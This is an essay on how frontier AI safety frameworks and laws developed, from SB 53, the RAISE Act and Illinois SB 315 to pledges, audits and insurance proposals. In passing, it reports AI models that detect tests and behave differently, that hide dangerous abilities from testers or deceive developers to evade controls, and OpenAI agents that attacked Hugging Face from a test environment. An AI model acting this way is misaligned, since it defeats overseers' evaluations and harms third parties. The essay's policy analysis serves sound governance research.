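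New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version in March 2026. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. That office might be able to tighten the requirements without new legislation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises companies to check whether their existing frameworks can help them comply. Having a voluntary code already in place can make a law easier to accept in this way.

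Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as largely modelled on the other two, but the Act also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*.

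The law firm Akerman found that neither of the other two states had a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. The Illinois audits fill that gap, but they assess compliance with a document that the developer wrote. Like the certifiers of Responsible Care and the auditors of Europe's disinformation code, the Illinois auditors may therefore have to approve a company whose framework requires little.

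The EU, by contrast, passed its AI Act first, in 2024, and then had a voluntary code drafted to spell out what the act requires. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft, and report serious incidents. These broad duties apply whether or not a developer signs the code.

The code resembles the companies' frameworks, but it also calls for outside evaluation. A developer can skip this if its model is similar to one already judged safe enough, or if it can't find suitable experts. The code also covers large-scale manipulation, a risk close to the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped from its framework in 2025. Of the four, the EU's rules come closest to a minimum safety standard, because a company can't escape the underlying legal duties by promising less.

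It is hard to tell how much the EU took from the companies. CSIS reports that largely the same companies, academics and campaigners helped shape both the code and the American bills, and that the texts developed together. The similarities therefore don't show that regulators simply copied the companies' practices.

### If a developer weakens its framework before a release

Suppose a Californian developer states in its framework that it will not release a model above a certain threshold without a particular safeguard. A new model crosses the threshold on 1 March, the safeguard isn't ready, and the company wants to release it on 10 March.

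If the company releases the model anyway, it breaks its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest to which this rule applies.

The company could instead rewrite the framework on 5 March, turning the safeguard from a requirement into a goal. SB 53 doesn't forbid this, and no official has to approve it. If the change is a "material modification", the company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. That gives it until 4 April, more than three weeks after the release. As DLA Piper (2025) points out, the law doesn't define "material modification", so a company could argue that a small change of wording doesn't count.

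The company must still publish, by the day of release, a summary of its risk assessments and the steps it took to follow its framework. A false statement in the summary could bring a separate fine. The framework must also describe how the company makes revisions, so a company that had promised to get its board's approval for changes would violate the law if it skipped that step. A prosecutor might also argue that the old text applied until the company published the new one, but the statute doesn't specify whether it did.

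The same 30-day rule will apply in Illinois from 2028. An auditor might record the change in its report but could not reverse it. In Europe, the developer would still have to assess and reduce the model's risks, whatever it had written in its own document.

Under American law, a company thus risks more by breaking a promise than by withdrawing it, and risks least by never making one. The online platforms faced a similar incentive when they cut their commitments on disinformation shortly before audits began.

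### A lawsuit over safety promises

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state brought two claims, one under its Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Neither is a direct claim under SB 53.

SB 53's reporting rules fit the hack poorly. Most of the incidents companies must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that contributes to harming more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. Companies must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

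The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides for fines, whereas the state's lawsuit asks the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. If a court agrees, companies could be held liable for breaking voluntary promises even without a law that mentions frameworks. That might make them more careful to keep their promises, or it might discourage them from making any, which was the worry of the Canadian chemical companies' lawyers in the 1980s.

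An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that California's suit singles out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The state's claims remain allegations.

### Two new voluntary pledges

Governments were still collecting voluntary pledges while these laws came in. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It sets out four layers of control. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

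Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the voluntary text that the White House and the companies released "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers self-regulation to government rules. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, complained in November that Trump "leaves AI regulation up to the companies themselves". Newsom is widely expected to run for president, so he has a political reason to attack, but it is fair to criticize the lack of enforcement. Responsible Care's outside audits also carried no penalties, and they made no detectable difference.

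The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Ten companies and six countries signed, and the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, as Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Only four of the ten companies (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI) were among the twelve that had published a frontier safety framework by December 2025. Mistral, which also signed in Paris, had promised in Seoul to publish one but had not done so by then, so its Paris signature is weak evidence of what it will do.

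Macron said the participants had made commitments on independent evaluation, sharing alerts about serious incidents, and the responsibility of developers. LawZero, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation, supports the declaration, but the French safety group CeSIA says it is too weak. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, so signatories could all install a shutdown switch and still disagree about when to use it. The Seoul commitments at least required each company to set its own limits.

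### California reconsiders what it gave up

SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, a much tougher bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. An early version of SB 53 required annual outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators dropped the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections before passing the bill.

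Newsom changed course after the 2026 incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that on 18 September he told state agencies to recommend stricter rules, including some from the bill he had vetoed. His order also sped up work on two newly signed laws. According to Random Lengths News, SB 813 sets up a system of independent organisations that can assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

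He presented the recommendations on 18 November. The table compares them with the vetoed bill and the existing law.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Guidance from a state board | None | Baseline standards set by the state |
| Independent checks | Required | Optional | Required during training, development and deployment |
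| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut models down | No requirement | Same as SB 1047, and the state could order a shutdown |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 48 hours |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No | Yes |

The state could order a shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

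Some proposals go beyond anything in SB 1047. The state could limit the use of AI to design new AI, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their own research. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would also license auditors and might assign them to companies, whereas Illinois lets each developer choose its own. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the developers will keep working with them. An auditor assigned by the state would have less reason to fear losing work over a critical report.

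None of this is binding. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign any that pass. Legislators weakened SB 53 as it advanced, and they could do the same to these proposals.

### Floor, ceiling or response to accidents

Karnofsky hoped that voluntary practices would become a minimum standard for regulation. This has partly happened in the United States, where laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a framework even if they never volunteered one. New York and Illinois built on California's version by requiring faster incident reports, and Illinois also requires audits. But Karnofsky has also said that regulation requiring ambitious safeguards has not come close to being enacted. The three state laws set minimum requirements for disclosure but do not specify how well a company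 must protect a model from theft or when it must stop, so each company still decides how safe its models have to be.

A critic could conclude that the frameworks limited how strict the laws became, because legislators required only what firms were already doing. CSIS finds that the most burdensome proposals failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. California removed provisions from SB 53, and New York dropped a requirement for outside evaluation and a ban on deploying models that posed too great a risk.

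Still, this pattern doesn't show that the frameworks caused the weakness. In the part of his 2024 veto message that CSIS quotes, Newsom gave a reason unrelated to the frameworks. He said a law that covered only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". The cuts to SB 53 were concessions to the bill's opponents, who might have demanded them even if no company had written a framework.

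California's law may have limited other states more than the frameworks did. CSIS suggests that the law had a "lock-in effect", after which the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly became more like it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) likewise finds that the three states use the same core template. But the limit was not very firm, since Illinois made audits compulsory less than ten months after California had left them out.

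The Hugging Face hack can't explain any of the three state laws, because Illinois enacted its law about two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the hack, and the other two states had acted earlier. The hack does largely explain why Newsom asked for stricter laws. He had not supported compulsory audits or a shutdown requirement even though developers' frameworks had been public for years, but he reconsidered both within two months of the hack. Politics probably also played a part, because the federal government had left room for a governor with national ambitions to act.

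On this evidence, legislators could use the frameworks as a document to require, and the accidents gave them a reason to specify its contents. Several of the stricter proposals came from the bill vetoed in 2024 rather than from the companies' documents. The frameworks may still be useful as a testbed, because state auditors could use tests that developers and groups like METR have built.

Congress could still turn the state laws into a legal ceiling. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that is built around the same basic duties as the state laws and would override state laws on AI development for three years. If it passed in that form, California might be unable to enforce state-set standards or a shutdown power even if its legislature adopted them.

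## How far the precedents apply to frontier AI

Researchers often use nuclear power as a precedent for AI safety. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls it the most direct parallel among the industries it covers, because an accident in either field could be catastrophic. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, finds the work on domestic safety rules "quite optimistic" about borrowing from nuclear power and other dangerous industries. But nuclear operators have the strictest self-regulation among the precedents, so the comparison overstates how strict voluntary AI codes are likely to become unless AI shares the features that made nuclear self-regulation strict.

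### Few firms and a shared reputation

Frontier AI has few developers, which favours tightening. Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, while about 160 American chemical firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1996. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists only six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

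Having only a few firms doesn't end free riding, though. In the earlier example, complying cost a firm 4 and created 10 of reputation for the whole industry. With five equal firms, each would get back only 2 of that 10, so it would still gain by dropping out. A firm would comply without any sanction only in an industry of two, where it would get back 5.

One developer's accident could hurt the others, depending on the kind of accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that customers can compare the day-to-day reliability of AI products, so a careful firm can stand out. But they can't see how well a developer guards against a rare disaster, and an "AI Three Mile Island" would probably damage the whole industry. The 2026 incidents partly support this. California sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, but its governor then recommended stricter rules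 that would apply to OpenAI's competitors too.

This shared exposure also favours tightening, but perhaps only after an accident. In 1975, Congress made American reactor operators share the cost of one another's major accidents. Trout notes that they still didn't create an effective self-regulatory body until after the Three Mile Island accident four years later. Shared exposure can also give companies a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge, and other nuclear operators pressed them to settle.

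### Harm that is hard to measure

Regulators can measure a chemical release or a car's exhaust, but frontier AI has no settled science of assessment, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They write that models soon outgrow the tests, evaluators don't report how uncertain their results are, and a model may change after it passes. Two of the three are former AI officials at American government agencies.

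Cheating may also be harder to prevent. European carmakers learned to do better in the laboratory test than on the road. An AI model can sometimes detect a test and change its behaviour, and Rost argues that even full access to the model's weights and training records doesn't solve this.

When safety is hard to measure, companies can more easily weaken their safeguards, because outsiders can't easily show that the change has made anyone less safe. An auditor can check whether a company followed a procedure, such as publishing its risk report on time or keeping its monitoring switched on, so codes will probably tighten most easily on procedures.

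### Speed and foreign rivals

Earlier codes took a long time to add mandatory outside checks. The American chemical industry's code took 17 years, from 1988 to 2005, and the European disinformation code took seven. If Illinois begins requiring audits in January 2028 as planned, frontier frameworks will have taken just over four years.

That is quick by historical standards but may still be too slow. Wildeford writes that AI regularly goes from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task within two or three years, so a model could pass several thresholds before the first compulsory audit. The frameworks can change much faster. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 between February and July 2026. Competition is the greater obstacle. It makes any safeguard that delays a model expensive, which gives developers a reason to retreat from commitments to pause in particular.

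Foreign competition makes the precedents harder to apply to AI. A badly run reactor abroad can't take an American utility's customers, but a foreign AI developer can compete almost anywhere. Three Chinese companies (Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax) signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework by December 2025. European carmakers faced a milder version of this problem because Japanese and Korean manufacturers made parallel promises. The later EU law covered new cars sold there, wherever the maker was based. A similar rule for AI would cover foreign developers, but it couldn't stop people from running a model they had already downloaded.

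### Antitrust limits on a joint pause

Developers could lose less by pausing if they agreed to do it together, but American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those that fix prices or limit output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by weighing the good effects against the bad. Felstead applies this distinction to four kinds of pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had described.

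| Kind of pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause if a member's model fails a safety test | Considerable, because a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output |
| Each developer signs separately with the same auditor and pauses if anyone's model fails | Uncertain, though objective tests and an independent auditor would help the defence |
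| A law requires the pause | None |

Felstead thinks even unfounded fears of an antitrust lawsuit may deter cooperation. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to say what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. An answer from federal agencies would help only partly, because state attorneys general and private parties can also bring antitrust cases. Pressure from state officials helped break up the climate alliances.

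Antitrust law mainly obstructs agreements to stop work and penalties for competitors that refuse to join, so it makes developers more likely to retreat from their most demanding promises. It leaves them free to cooperate in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to share information. The obstacle to joint pauses is a good argument for legislation, since developers that want to pause together could do so without antitrust risk if a law required it.

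### Disasters nobody can learn from

Most of the earlier codes tightened after an accident. Stelling and colleagues share Wildeford's doubt that AI can follow this pattern. They add that a model might hide a dangerous ability from its testers, so a disaster could be the first clear warning.

This objection is strongest for biological weapons. It is weaker for escaped AI agents, which have already caused smaller accidents that served as warnings. Rules on containing agents will therefore probably tighten, while rules against rarer and deadlier misuse will probably stall.

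### The case for optimism

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Simpson, Ortega and Trager studied aviation and nuclear power and concluded that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in AI safety because they draw on developers' expertise and resources. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) was more cautious, arguing that self-regulation could build the infrastructure that formal regulation needs but would probably be insufficient on its own.

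On this view, a few developers who all fear a disaster have good reason to police one another. They also depend on skilled staff who may object to careless work. Wildeford's account of Google shows that staff pressure can help win a commitment but may fail to keep it in place. Google made its 2018 promise about weapons and surveillance after employees protested against a military project. It later fired employees for protesting against a contract with Israel, and then dropped the promise.

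Self-interest may be more reliable. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes an official of INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, as saying that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so preventing one pays for itself. Stopping AI agents from attacking other companies probably does too, given the lawsuits and lost training time that can follow. A long pause, or security good enough to keep out foreign intelligence agencies, does not pay for itself in this way.

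### The case for pessimism

Wildeford, who also sets out the optimistic case, describes competition between developers as a prisoner's dilemma in which each can gain market share by taking less care than the others. Felstead, too, fears a race to the bottom.

Developers also write their own thresholds, often in terms too vague for outsiders to verify, and outside checks are mostly optional. Rost compared six AI governance arrangements and describes the voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design. He acknowledges that they may be weak because companies wanted them that way, rather than because powerful AI is inherently hard to govern. If so, better design could help.

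The pessimists have the stronger case on expensive promises, because competition, foreign rivals and antitrust law all work against such promises. The optimists are more convincing about measures that are cheap or that protect the developer itself. The remedies below are meant to make it in developers' own interest to keep some of the expensive promises, by giving them more to lose if they break or withdraw them.

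### Explaining changes and announcing them early

Outsiders could show how far the platforms had cut their disinformation commitments because each platform's lists were public. AI frameworks need a similar public record. Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers publish a log of every change and the reasons for it. Under that rule, Google DeepMind would have had to explain why it replaced the names of three oversight councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

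A log makes a retreat visible but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic removed its pause promise and explained why at length. Companies may also write bland reasons if they expect a prosecutor to read them.

Advance notice of changes to a safety framework would give critics time to respond. The Science Based Targets initiative published two drafts of its new climate standard, and then the final text almost eight months before it took effect, so outsiders could see which requirements it had dropped. California's law, by contrast, lets an AI developer publish a material change to its framework up to 30 days after making it. Legislators could instead require 30 days' notice before a developer loosens a rule, while letting it tighten rules immediately.

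The main objection to a notice period is that developers wrote many of their rules as guesses about models that didn't yet exist, and it would keep a bad guess in force for longer. That adds to the pressure on staff that Karnofsky described. Companies may also promise less if they expect withdrawing to be hard, as the platforms did before their audits. To limit the damage, developers could be allowed to change a rule immediately if an independent reviewer agrees that it is useless or harmful. Someone would also have to decide which changes count as loosening, since Anthropic called its narrower security standard of May 2025 a minor revision.

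### Auditing safety as well as paperwork

AI audits could easily turn out like Responsible Care's, which checked management systems and made no detectable difference. Before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised roughly yearly outside reviews but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", as Stelling and colleagues quote it. None of the twelve companies they studied promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

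METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is a better example, because METR examined whether the company's conclusion about its own models was right. Illinois could ask its auditors to do this as well as check compliance.

In a substantive audit, an auditor can say that a safeguard looks weak, and how confident they are in that finding, without certifying that anything is safe. Nguyen and colleagues would object that the science isn't ready. They advise certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than passing a model on a single date, and saying plainly that early evaluations are provisional. This is sensible advice about certificates, but it doesn't rule out an audit of this kind.

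Who pays the auditor also matters. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which motor insurers fund to rate cars, as a better model. Those insurers want accurate ratings because they pay for crashes. They also have a great many crashes to learn from, an advantage that insurers of catastrophic AI risks would lack.

### Insurance and government contracts

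Nuclear operators with poor inspection grades pay more for insurance. Trout proposes something similar for AI: a legal duty for the main developers to insure against catastrophe, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own together. The insurer would monitor its members and could fund safety research that no single company wants to pay for. Because the law would require membership, Trout expects it to shield cooperation on safety from antitrust claims. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.)

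Insurance can help a voluntary code become law. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, model building codes have no legal force until American states or towns adopt them. States and towns nearly always do, because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its code and set prices accordingly.

But insurers have been pulling back from AI, as the title of the CSIS article indicates. They have little history to help them price a catastrophe, and Trout estimates that commercial insurance can cover at most about $20 billion, far less than a severe pandemic would cost. A developer may also expect the government to rescue it. Nuclear operators already had liability insurance before Three Mile Island, and it didn't prevent the accident. Trout thinks an insurer owned by its members would do better than the ordinary insurer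 that provided that coverage.

Lenox suggests another reward, favouring a code's members when awarding government contracts. He would do this only for codes that keep out firms seeking an undeserved reputation. He and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programmes and found that the ones that avoided attracting dirtier firms had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. For AI, a government could buy only from developers that had passed an independent audit. But officials who consider a model vital to national security may keep buying it even if its developer fails the audit.

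### A legal floor under the promises

Danish firms that broke their energy agreements had to repay their whole tax rebate, so they knew in advance what failure would cost. European carmakers faced no such rule when they missed their 2008 target, and the law that replaced their agreement didn't fully apply until 2015.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed minimum federal standards that every large AI developer's framework would have to meet (ARI 2026). A company could promise more and later withdraw those promises, but it would still have to meet the legal minimum. The rules would cover developers that had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and had begun or finished training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. As a last resort, the government could ask a court to halt a model's development or use.

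If legislators write a standard too early, it could require the wrong safeguard for years. Rigid promises have the same problem, but a law is harder to correct. Legislators might also set the minimum at what companies already do. But delay has drawbacks too. ARI says that the Trump administration is already regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers would at least know what they have to do if there were a written minimum.

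### An inspection body for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body. Nguyen and colleagues report that it is modelled on FINRA, a broker-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under government supervision. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities. In line with the incrementalist argument, taking part would be voluntary at first and would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. New Project Media's *Google white paper outlines regulatory path for AI energy infrastructure* describes a similar proposal from Google, which also uses the body responsible for the reliability of North America's electricity grid as a model.

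An inspection body on INPO's model would test finished products and also visit developers repeatedly to study how they run their systems. This matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, so a review shortly before release might have come too late. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want any agreement to guarantee both long-term funding and access to models that only the developer's staff use.

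They also warn that industry funding could compromise the evaluators, as it did the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and that a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies. INPO relies on inspectors on loan from competitors, an arrangement AI developers might find hard to accept because they are so protective of their research. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum as a possible beginning but thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

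INPO itself is having trouble attracting newcomers. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later or that it was too early to commit. An AI body that today's leading companies set up could have the same difficulty with later start-ups, unless the law made membership compulsory.

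A successful industry body might also weaken the regulator behind it. When officials considered copying INPO for offshore drilling in 2010, the co-chairman of the Deepwater Horizon spill commission said a new organisation would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Yet Camacho reports that the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has cited the nuclear industry's strong safety culture to justify a plan for fewer government inspections.
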